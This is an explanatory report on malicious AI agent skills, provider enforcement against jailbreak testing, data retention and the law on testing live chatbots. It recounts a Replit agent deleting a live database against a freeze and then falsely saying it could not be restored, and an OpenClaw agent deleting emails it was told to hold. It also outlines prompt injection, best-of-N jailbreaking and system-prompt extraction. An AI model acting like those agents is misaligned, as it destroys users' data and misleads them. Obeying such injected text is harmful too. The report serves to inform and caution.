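Marketplaces' own scanners give even higher figures. In March 2026, Holzbauer and colleagues assembled 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. The marketplaces had flagged 6.0% of skills on SkillsDirectory, 23% on Skills.sh and 46.8% on ClawHub. Some of that variation comes from differences between the scanners. ClawHub's own scanner failed 41.9% of the ClawHub skills it checked, while one made by Cisco failed 16.7%. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, at least one flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

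Scanners normally examine a skill by itself, but Holzbauer and colleagues also considered the GitHub repository that contains it along with other code and documentation. From skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated as risky, they drew a random sample of 3,000 pairs of skills and repositories and were able to assess 2,887. A language model then judged whether each skill fitted its repository and whether the repository looked malicious. It found a suspicious repository in 15 pairs, or 0.52%. Two researchers inspected 18 repositories themselves and considered all of them benign.

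This suggests that most of the warnings were false alarms. The 0.52% is a share of the skills that scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, and it excludes ClawHub, which stores skills directly and so has no repository to examine. ClawHub had the highest rate of warnings and many of the known attacks. A respectable project can also contain a malicious skill, and the language model read at most a few hundred lines from each.

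Scanners raise so many false alarms because useful skills often do the same things as malicious ones. A weather skill, for instance, may have to read the user's access key and send it to the weather service, which can look like theft. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, reports that 28 of the 34 critical findings in one scan came from rules that flag skills that both read a stored setting and contact a server. The library's maintainers consider this pattern a systematic false alarm, although they fixed a real problem that a similar rule had found.

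### Rates after checking by hand

Several teams have scanned large collections of skills and then reviewed the suspicious ones themselves. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran each suspicious skill in an isolated environment with fake passwords to see whether it would steal them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 620 flagged skills from seven registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) covers three marketplaces, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covers ClawHub as it stood on 20 April 2026.

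| Study | Source of the skills | Skills scanned | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | Three marketplaces, including ClawHub | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two registries, not including ClawHub | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries, including ClawHub | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
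| *From Instructions to Exploits* | ClawHub | 66,157 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mostly ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |

These are minimum rates, because the researchers reviewed only what their tools had flagged. The rates also depend on reviewers' judgement. In the study with the lowest rate, two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were tools for security testing and 27 were false alarms. They couldn't agree about the other 121. Counting all 121 as malicious would raise the rate from 0.10% to 0.19%.

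Much higher rates circulated in early 2026. *SkillGate* (2026) cites 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites over 800, and both describe their figure as roughly 20% of the registry. Such rates may have been accurate for a small registry in the middle of an attack, since a few people can publish many skills. Two accounts were responsible for 88% of the 627 malicious skills in the April snapshot. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 were left after they removed identical copies.

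Removals also changed the rate, so the risk of picking a malicious skill at random depended heavily on the month. By 15 July 2026, only 23 of those 627 skills still appeared in ClawHub's records, and 19 of those 23 were labeled malicious.

### What scanners miss

After the first attacks, ClawHub began checking skills with its own scanner, ClawScan, and with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five harmful skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

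Two of them posed as assistants for financial traders and led to software that steals data from Macs. Both supposedly needed setup first, and pointed to a page with a command to paste into the terminal, much like the self-XSS scams described earlier. One of the two had passed ClawHub's automated audit. A third skill delivered similar software and included a file so large that many scanners would have skipped it.

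The other two made money without any conventional malware. One gave financial advice with links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched its list of products from the publisher's server every time, so the publisher could change the advice after the skill had passed a review. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to push up the price of a token. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases don't establish how often skills are malicious, but they show that a skill marked "pass" on ClawHub could still be malicious.

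*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious skills, most of them generated for the test, and 4,000 harmless ones. VirusTotal flagged only 4 harmless skills but missed 78% of the malicious ones, although it did much better on those that had actually been in circulation. The best scanner overall, one from the software company Sentry that uses a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones.

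That error rate would be a problem on a real marketplace, where malicious skills are rare. If 100 of a registry's 10,000 skills were malicious, close to ClawHub's rate in April, Sentry's scanner would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 2,300 harmless skills. Only about 4% of its warnings would be correct, and users who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

A scanner's results also vary between tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In the earlier study that produced the 0.10% rate, the scanner caught only 10 of 65 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. The samples differed, and the scanner's settings may have too, so both results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a particular skill.

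Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that the three scanners whose results ClawHub displays disagreed about 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Xiong and Zhang then compared the scanners with human reviewers on 276 skills. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, which included risky skills as well as malicious ones. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a closer look.

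### Known victims

There is much less evidence about people who were harmed. Snyk says it doesn't assume that every malicious skill led to a successful attack, and Unit 42 gives no count of victims. *SKILLLITE* cites a June 2026 report from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, about a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps. *SKILLLITE* doesn't report how many ran them or what they lost.

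### What this means for a forum prompt

None of these rates is a good estimate for the prompt the office worker found. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills that had been in circulation, and 86.3% relied on a fake requirement to install other software first. Only 12, or 1.7%, mainly attacked the agent itself, for example by changing its goals or telling it to ignore its rules. A chatbot that can't run programs can't install anything, so most of these attacks would fail in an ordinary chat unless the user carried out the steps by hand.

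Text seems to play a much larger role in other studies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues detected prompt injection in 91% of their confirmed malicious skills, and Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the harmful elements in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in program code. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions. For example, an instruction to install fake software is deceptive text, but Guo and colleagues classify a skill with such an instruction by the malware it delivers. Attackers do use text to persuade agents, but usually to get a program running.

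Two of Snyk's 76 malicious skills were closer to a forum jailbreak. They contained text in the style of DAN, an early family of jailbreak prompts, and added hidden characters to everything the agent wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that these skills took no malicious action as such. Guo and colleagues found code in the same two skills for rewriting the agent's instructions so that it would collect other agents' system prompts. Public skills have therefore already combined jailbreak text with instructions that serve someone other than the user, but two examples don't show how common this is.

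The share of forum prompts that are malicious could be lower than the share of skills, because a thief gains less from a prompt that reaches only a chat window. It could also be higher on some forums, since few scan prompts for attacks on the user, and posting a prompt takes even less effort than publishing a skill. The comparison becomes more relevant as the assistant gains more access, because a prompt pasted into an agent that can run commands has much the same power as a skill.

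### Downloads and upvotes

Popularity is weak evidence of safety. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that people can inflate download counts, and they saw many malicious skills with significant counts before ClawHub removed those skills. Reviews are often missing. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of ClawHub's skills had neither a star nor a comment.

The most used skills on a popular list may be safer than the rest, since Snyk's scanner found no critical issues in the top 100 on Skills.sh. But Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners flagged 16.2% of Skills.sh skills with more than 1,000 installs, not much less than the 19.3% for all skills. Most flags seem to be false alarms, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether popular skills are less likely to be malicious.

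A skill can also keep its download count after its contents change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven GitHub repositories whose old addresses an attacker could have claimed. One of those skills had 2,032 downloads. An attacker who claimed its repository's old address could have replaced the skill's contents, and new users would still have seen the old count.

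Upvotes on a forum prompt are even weaker evidence that it is safe, because voters mostly judge whether it got past a refusal. They may also have tried it in an account with nothing connected, where an instruction to search a mailbox would have had no effect.

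## What jailbreak testing does to the tester's own account and records

Even if the forum prompt contains nothing hidden, the provider may treat the office worker's test as a breach of its rules. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for an account warning. A failed jailbreak can therefore count too, though the worker may see an ordinary refusal and assume that nothing more will happen.

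### From the message to a human reviewer

Software checks a test message first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The assistant may then refuse, end the conversation or, in some products, pass the request to a weaker model. It may also answer normally, but the software may still have flagged the message.

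When OpenAI's software flags an account or conversation, trained staff review the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, then decide whether to act, investigate further or dismiss the flag. This context can help someone who was only curious. But the reviewer may also read other material in the same chat, which for the office worker could include that morning's email.

Google has people review some personal Gemini chats to improve its services and to deal with violations of its terms. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Temporary chats aren't reviewed to improve the product, but people may still read them for safety reasons.

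A first offence often leads only to a warning. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracked each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse. Its current help page also describes warnings that can lead to closure, but doesn't specify how many a user gets. For customers of its programming interface (API), Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the whole account. One employee's jailbreak tests could therefore count against an account that also runs the company's live product.

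Many jailbreaks present a request as fiction, but this doesn't necessarily protect the user. OpenAI bans people who try to get sexual stories about children out of its models, and reports them to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, when apparent abuse material is involved. Some shared jailbreaks are sexual role-plays, and a tester who has read only the first few lines of a prompt may not know what the rest contains.

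### When a company tells the police

Most bans involve only the company and the user. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it has recently loosened its criteria. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the change in a letter to the Canadian government about the attack in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's software had detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned it but didn't tell the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Under the new criteria, a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to refer an account to the police, and O'Leary says the company would refer the attacker's account today.

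OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company didn't say how many led to arrests, how the total compared with earlier quarters or how many conversations it had checked. The number is tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and someone trying to unlock a "developer mode" is very unlikely to be referred. A test that imitates planning an attack on a real person is more likely to be taken seriously.

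Rijo also describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, this matters to testers too, because a prompt can look much worse without the rest of the conversation.

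Governments can also request records themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 75 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. These numbers are also small, and they don't show whether any requests involved jailbreaks.

### How long the records last

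If the worker deletes the chat after the test, it disappears from the screen at once, but the provider still has a copy. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* both give 30 days as the normal limit for keeping it. The two companies' rules differ more for chats that a system has flagged or a person has reviewed.

| Personal account | Ordinary chats | Deleted chats | Flagged or reviewed chats |
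|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days, or longer for security or legal reasons | No fixed period given |
| Claude | No fixed limit, but the user can delete them | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Flagged chats up to 2 years, and their safety scores up to 7 years |
| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | The privacy notice gives no period | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |

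Anthropic is the most specific about how long it keeps records of flagged chats. It can keep safety scores, which record how its automated systems classified a conversation, for five years longer than the conversation. OpenAI says only that it may keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal obligations, so a ChatGPT user can't tell how long a flagged test will be kept. Google's notice gives no separate retention period for flagged chats, although it allows longer storage to prevent abuse.

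Temporary chats leave records too. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours. If a Claude user lets Anthropic train models on their chats, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years.

Disconnecting the mailbox after the test stops the assistant's future access to it, but according to OpenAI, chats that already contain data from the emails remain until the user deletes them. Files can stay in a separate library even after the user deletes the chat.

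On a work account, the employer may control the records. Google lets administrators keep Gemini app conversations for up to 36 months, and conversations in the Gemini panel beside Gmail or Docs indefinitely. ChatGPT Enterprise also lets administrators decide how long to keep chats. Google gives administrators logs of how employees use Gemini, too. It says nobody outside the organisation reviews a business customer's content without permission, but the worker's own IT department may still find out about the test.

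For API customers, OpenAI and Anthropic normally delete messages and replies within 30 days. Some businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which the provider normally doesn't store them at all. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets the same two-year and seven-year limits for flagged business chats as for flagged personal ones.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also required most customers with zero-retention agreements to accept 30 days of data storage to use its strongest models, including Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. A curious person who keeps rewording a forum prompt to see what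 gets through could produce a similar pattern.

Anthropic says its staff can't read this stored data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

### What a suspension costs

A suspended user can lose their chat history, a paid subscription and any work that depends on the account. Three posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe such losses. *Caught in a False-Positive Wave?* describes losing a personal ChatGPT Plus account and an API account on the same day, along with access for a small bot that wrote video scripts. In *Account Deactivated*, a user with "years of work" in ChatGPT asks to at least retrieve the data. *Account Deactivated in Error* comes from a developer who had just paid $200 for ChatGPT Pro.

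All three posts give only the user's side, and none is about testing jailbreaks. They are better evidence of what people lose than of whether OpenAI was wrong. But OpenAI's own policy confirms that the company may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, so a spare account is poor protection for the main one.

Anthropic sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if an individual member's account is in good standing, so one person's tests could, in principle, interrupt their colleagues' work. People use Gemini through the same Google account as Gmail and Drive, so a suspension of the entire account would cut off their email and files as well as the chatbot.

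Anthropic lets people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data or delete the account, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's help page on account closures explains how to appeal but doesn't mention exporting chats. For the user with years of work in ChatGPT, an appeal may have been the only way to recover that work. OpenAI's support staff reviewed the case and advised the user to appeal again.

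### Appeals

OpenAI includes an appeal link in its suspension and closure emails, and has a form for people who can't access a closure email. OpenAI asks for relevant details of the account's activity and an explanation of why the decision was wrong. Users have to log in to the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form. Neither company's instructions give a deadline for a decision, and Anthropic warns that replies are currently slower than usual.

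It is also unclear whether a person reads every appeal. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviewed appeals against account terminations. But the bot developer received a rejection within seconds and concluded that it was automated. On its current help page, OpenAI promises a review but doesn't specify who carries it out.

The office worker's case would be awkward to make because the record would show that they sent the offending lines, even if a stranger wrote them and the worker never read them. OpenAI has a separate process for unauthorised access, but it doesn't quite fit someone who pasted the text themselves.

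Some jailbreakers get their accounts back. OpenAI banned Pliny the Liberator, who openly publishes jailbreaks, in 2025 and later reinstated the account. But Pliny has a large following and is well known to the AI companies, so this case is weak evidence of an unknown user's chances.

### Enforcement and its mistakes

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. In the same January–June period, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

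About 11% of appeals succeeded, if the two figures cover roughly the same cases. The overturned bans equal only about 0.4% of all bans in the period. Neither percentage is the error rate, because some people with a good case won't appeal and fraudsters may appeal too. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries and doesn't break the total down by reason, so the figures don't show how many people lost an account for testing a jailbreak, or how many of those bans were mistakes.

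OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including the number of accounts it bans. Testers would learn more from the number of bans for bypassing safeguards, and how many of those OpenAI reversed, than from another overall total.

The companies have good reasons to act on jailbreak attempts. A curious user and a criminal can paste the same text, and software can't reliably tell their motives apart. A company that waits for proof of harm may act too late. Anthropic wants to detect espionage and data extortion, where each request may look harmless on its own. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the person's name became public.

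Researchers have complained that this enforcement also catches people who test in good faith. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that companies had suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. The leading commercial models require an account, so a ban can also stop a researcher's other work. The paper describes researchers choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts, because they didn't know what the companies would tolerate.

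Much of this evidence came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it doesn't show how common such suspensions were. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish appeal procedures, which addresses part of the complaint. Longpre and colleagues wanted more: a safe harbour (a promise not to punish good-faith research), with trusted universities or nonprofits vouching for accounts, or a transparent way for suspended researchers to challenge the decision. That seems reasonable, because the need to stop dangerous users justifies checking suspicious accounts but not leaving a wrongly banned researcher without an explanation.

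### How a private test can surface later

Testers often want to show other people what a prompt did, and a public chat link makes that easy. In summer 2025, some ChatGPT conversations shared through such links appeared in Google's search results. The users had selected an option to make the chats discoverable, but many probably didn't realise what that meant. OpenAI then removed the option. Shared Grok chats also appeared in search results that August. A link to a jailbreak test can expose everything else in the conversation, including private details the user typed before pasting the prompt.

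A lawsuit can force a provider to keep chats that users have deleted. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI obtained a court order that made it keep chats it would normally have erased. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as most API use. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero-retention arrangements.

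OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but as of its last update in October, it still held some user data from April to September. It said that only a small legal and security team could access the data, and that it wasn't giving the data to the newspaper "at this time". In a separate dispute in the same case, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, and a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and similar details lowers the risk to users, but a test that included a pasted email could still identify someone.

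If a company fails, its records can also pass to a new owner. Character.AI, which lets people chat with fictional characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction, subject to court approval. Character.AI says adults' data will move to the buyer with the service, but the accounts and data of under-18s won't. If the court approves the sale, a company that an adult user has never dealt with may hold the chat in which they once tried a jailbreak.

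## Testing production systems: damage, permission and the law

Losing an account mostly hurts the person who ran the test. A test on a live system can also hurt colleagues, customers or job applicants who never agreed to take part, and it can be a crime.

### What a live test does to other people

Suppose the office worker's employer also runs its own assistant, which answers staff questions using the company's customer files. The worker pastes the forum prompt into it to see whether it will drop its restrictions. If it does, it may show the worker a real customer's address and order history, and anyone who receives a screenshot will see them too. The company may also have to work out whether this is a data breach that it must report. Some privacy laws are unclear on that point, according to HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) for other companies.

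If a live assistant has tools, they act on real accounts. A refund that would be simulated in a test copy pays out real money, and nobody can unsend an email to a customer. When several people share an assistant's memory, an instruction saved during the test can affect the answers colleagues get the following week. Test messages also end up in the same logs as real ones, and staff who use those logs to count complaints or pick training examples may mistake them for real ones.

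Even a failed test can cost a company money. If it sets off an alert at night, the security team has to investigate to find out whether it came from a curious colleague or an attacker. Companies often pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, so a script that tries hundreds of prompts adds to the bill and may slow the service for everyone else. Anthropic's rules for people who look for flaws in its software prohibit disrupting its systems, including by using tools that generate a lot of traffic.

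The risks also depend on whose system it is. An employee can first ask what the assistant can access, warn the people who monitor alerts and get permission. A login provided for work isn't permission to attack the system, and an employee who attacks it without permission could lose their job. The employer may not be able to authorize every test, because the software often belongs to a supplier, which may rent the model from another company.

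A tester has none of these advantages with someone else's customer-service bot. The company invites the public to ask about tickets or deliveries, not to test its security. An outsider may not learn that the bot can access other customers' records until one of those records appears.

### Two agents that damaged live data

In July 2025 and February 2026, AI agents damaged their users' live data. Both users had relied on written instructions to restrain the agent, and those instructions failed without a jailbreak or an attacker.

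Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs code from requests in plain English. The agent then deleted the app's live database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies, and that the agent had received eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

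According to Fortune (2025), the agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. That is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can write a plausible confession without having access to what caused its actions. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, and he recovered it manually. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that would also reverse database changes.

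At the time, the development and published versions of a Replit app shared one database, so SaaStr's days of apparently harmless experiments had all run on live data. SaaStr had assumed that each version had its own database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company separated the development and production databases, made it easier to restore old versions and added a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app uses the production database while the editor keeps using the development one.

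Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, first used an OpenClaw agent on a separate, small "toy" inbox, which it sorted for weeks without trouble. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she said so (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). It began deleting emails anyway. Yue said in a post that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

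Yue blamed "compaction", in which the agent's software replaces older parts of the context with a summary when there is too much text for the model to read at once. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. The toy inbox was too small, so tests there could not have revealed the problem. Yue said the weeks of success had made her overconfident, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

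Her explanation may be incomplete. Yue had earlier tried to remove all of the agent's instructions to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Accounts also differ on how much the agent deleted. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, as saying that Yue lost her entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

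The freeze and the instruction to wait were both only text in an agent's context. If the OpenClaw agent had lacked permission to delete emails, it couldn't have deleted any, even after losing the instruction. A jailbreak that makes a model ignore its instructions deliberately removes the same kind of protection, so anyone who tries one on a live agent can rely only on technical limits, such as permissions, to prevent damage.

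### Outsiders who tested company chatbots

In 2025, most McDonald's franchisees recruited through McHire, a Paradox.ai platform on which a chatbot named Olivia collected applicants' contact details and preferred shifts. On 30 June 2025, the security researchers Carroll and Curry reported that they could retrieve applicants' names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and chats with Olivia. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025), they put the number of applicants whose data was accessible at more than 64 million.

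Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) disputes part of this, saying that most of the chat records had no link to a candidate and contained no personal information. According to the company, the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained personal details, and nobody else had used the account that gave them access. If Paradox is right, fewer than 64 million people had their details exposed, although the company has an obvious interest in a lower number. Even by its account, the researchers saw the personal details of five applicants who had not agreed to be part of a security test.

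The researchers didn't need a jailbreak because the flaws were ordinary ones in the website around the chatbot. They had tried a prompt injection on Olivia while applying for a job at their local McDonald's, but the bot seemed to choose from fixed replies. They thought the attempt had probably ruined their chances with whoever reviewed the application. Even a failed test can reach staff who don't know it is a test.

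Paradox had no public contact for security reports, so Carroll and Curry emailed whoever they could find. McDonald's replied within 40 minutes, and the login the researchers had used stopped working in under two hours. Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the problems. It thanked the researchers, accepted responsibility and announced a security contact and a bug bounty. McDonald's said it was disappointed in Paradox, according to news reports cited by Communications of the ACM.

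The train operator Eurostar responded much worse to a less serious finding. Pen Test Partners, a UK security firm, tested Eurostar's public chatbot without a contract. The firm got past the chatbot's restrictions, extracted internal information such as its system prompt, and made it display web code in the chat window, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) and City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*.

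Eurostar said the bot had no access to other systems and no sensitive customer data was at risk. The testers said they hadn't tried to reach other users' conversations. They were mainly concerned about what the same flaws could allow if Eurostar later connected the bot to bookings or accounts. The warning is reasonable, but revealing a system prompt does little harm by itself.

Pen Test Partners reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 to the email address in Eurostar's published disclosure policy. It got no reply to that email or to a second one a week later. After nearly a month, the firm messaged Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, who told it to report the flaws through the programme it had already used. Eurostar had changed or outsourced its process in the meantime and had no record of the report. The firm says a security executive then suggested that its persistence could look like blackmail.

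Eurostar later admitted that it had overlooked the first email. It told City AM that it had addressed the issues promptly, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. City AM reports that Eurostar eventually fixed the flaws, but Pen Test Partners said it didn't know whether the company had fixed them all.

Blackmail requires a threat, and Pen Test Partners says it made none. Still, an uninvited tester who keeps contacting a company that hasn't replied takes a risk that a contractor with a signed agreement largely avoids.

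### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

A provider's terms of service are a contract. Someone who breaks them by pasting in a jailbreak can lose their account, and Longpre and colleagues note that the company could also take legal action. To convict that person of a crime, however, a prosecutor has to prove that they broke a particular statute, which for live systems is usually a law on unauthorised access to computers.

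In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 covers practically any computer connected to the internet. It makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It is also an offence to intentionally cause damage without authorisation by sending a program or command, and damage can include deleting data. Victims can also sue, usually if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating.

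Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a rule on how to use a computer was enough for a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It held that people do so when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as certain files or databases, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to obtain.

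By that reasoning, someone who pastes a jailbreak into their own chatbot account and gets a rude poem has probably breached a contract without violating the CFAA. They were entitled to send messages to the model and receive replies. They could still break another law by what they do with a reply.

Getting a shop's bot to show another customer's order is riskier, because that record is meant to be off limits. A prosecutor could argue that the bot's instructions barred access to it. The defence could answer that the system didn't bar access if it gave out the record on request. *Van Buren* doesn't settle this, because the court left open whether limits on access must be technical or can also come from contracts and policies.

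In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The researcher must be accessing the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must try to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Under the policy, merely breaking a website's terms also isn't enough for charges. But the department can change the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

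It may not protect all AI testing either, as Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For instance, a researcher who checks whether a model gives biased answers may not be looking for a security flaw. The office worker would fit the definition even less well, since hoping to unlock hidden features isn't security research.

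Copyright law was a separate worry. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and an existing one covers good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI models for bias and other harmful behaviour.

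In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, refused to grant AI researchers an explicit exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The office concluded that the problems the researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. The refusal doesn't make jailbreaking illegal, and the office's reasoning suggests that Section 1201 may not be the main obstacle to the researchers' work.

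The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in some ways. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3 covers acts that a person knows are unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer or its data or are reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Someone who knowingly tests a company's live agent without permission, using a prompt they haven't read, may therefore be liable even if they meant no harm.

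The Act has no defence for researchers who act in the public interest, so a tester in Pen Test Partners' position depends heavily on the consent of the company being tested. City AM understands that Pen Test Partners' reports were within the scope of Eurostar's disclosure policy, which would help the firm if the policy also authorised the testing. In December 2025 the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws, provided they follow certain safeguards, but researchers won't have that protection unless Parliament changes the law.

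Both countries' laws consider what a person knew or intended. This could help the worker if a hidden line in the forum prompt made an assistant search a colleague's files, but the worker would still have to explain why they were testing a jailbreak there.

### What permission has to cover

Permission removes much of this uncertainty if it comes from somebody entitled to give it and is clear about what it covers. A manager's remark that it's fine to experiment with the assistant is too vague. The office worker would be much safer with an email that names the system and account to use, sets the dates, lists the data that is off limits and gives a number to call if something goes wrong. If a supplier runs part of the system, the worker may need its permission too.

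An AI assistant can't check who is testing a system or what authorisation they have. Anthropic says these two facts separate legitimate security testing from an attack. Fable 5's classifiers usually can't determine them either, so they are designed to block requests for hacking help, even from professional testers.

A bug bounty can give strangers permission in advance to test a company's systems. The company lists the systems and kinds of flaw it wants people to test, and this list is the programme's scope. Someone who tests outside that scope may have no protection, and the best-known programmes often leave out jailbreaks. As of May 2026, the rules of Anthropic's security bounty exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them instead.

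In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems, which also excludes jailbreaks. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes control of a user's agent and leaks the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI might therefore be more interested in a hidden instruction that stole the worker's email than in the jailbreak around it.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which people must apply to join, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Accepted testers get free access to a model with the current classifiers but may use it only for authorised testing. They must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it.

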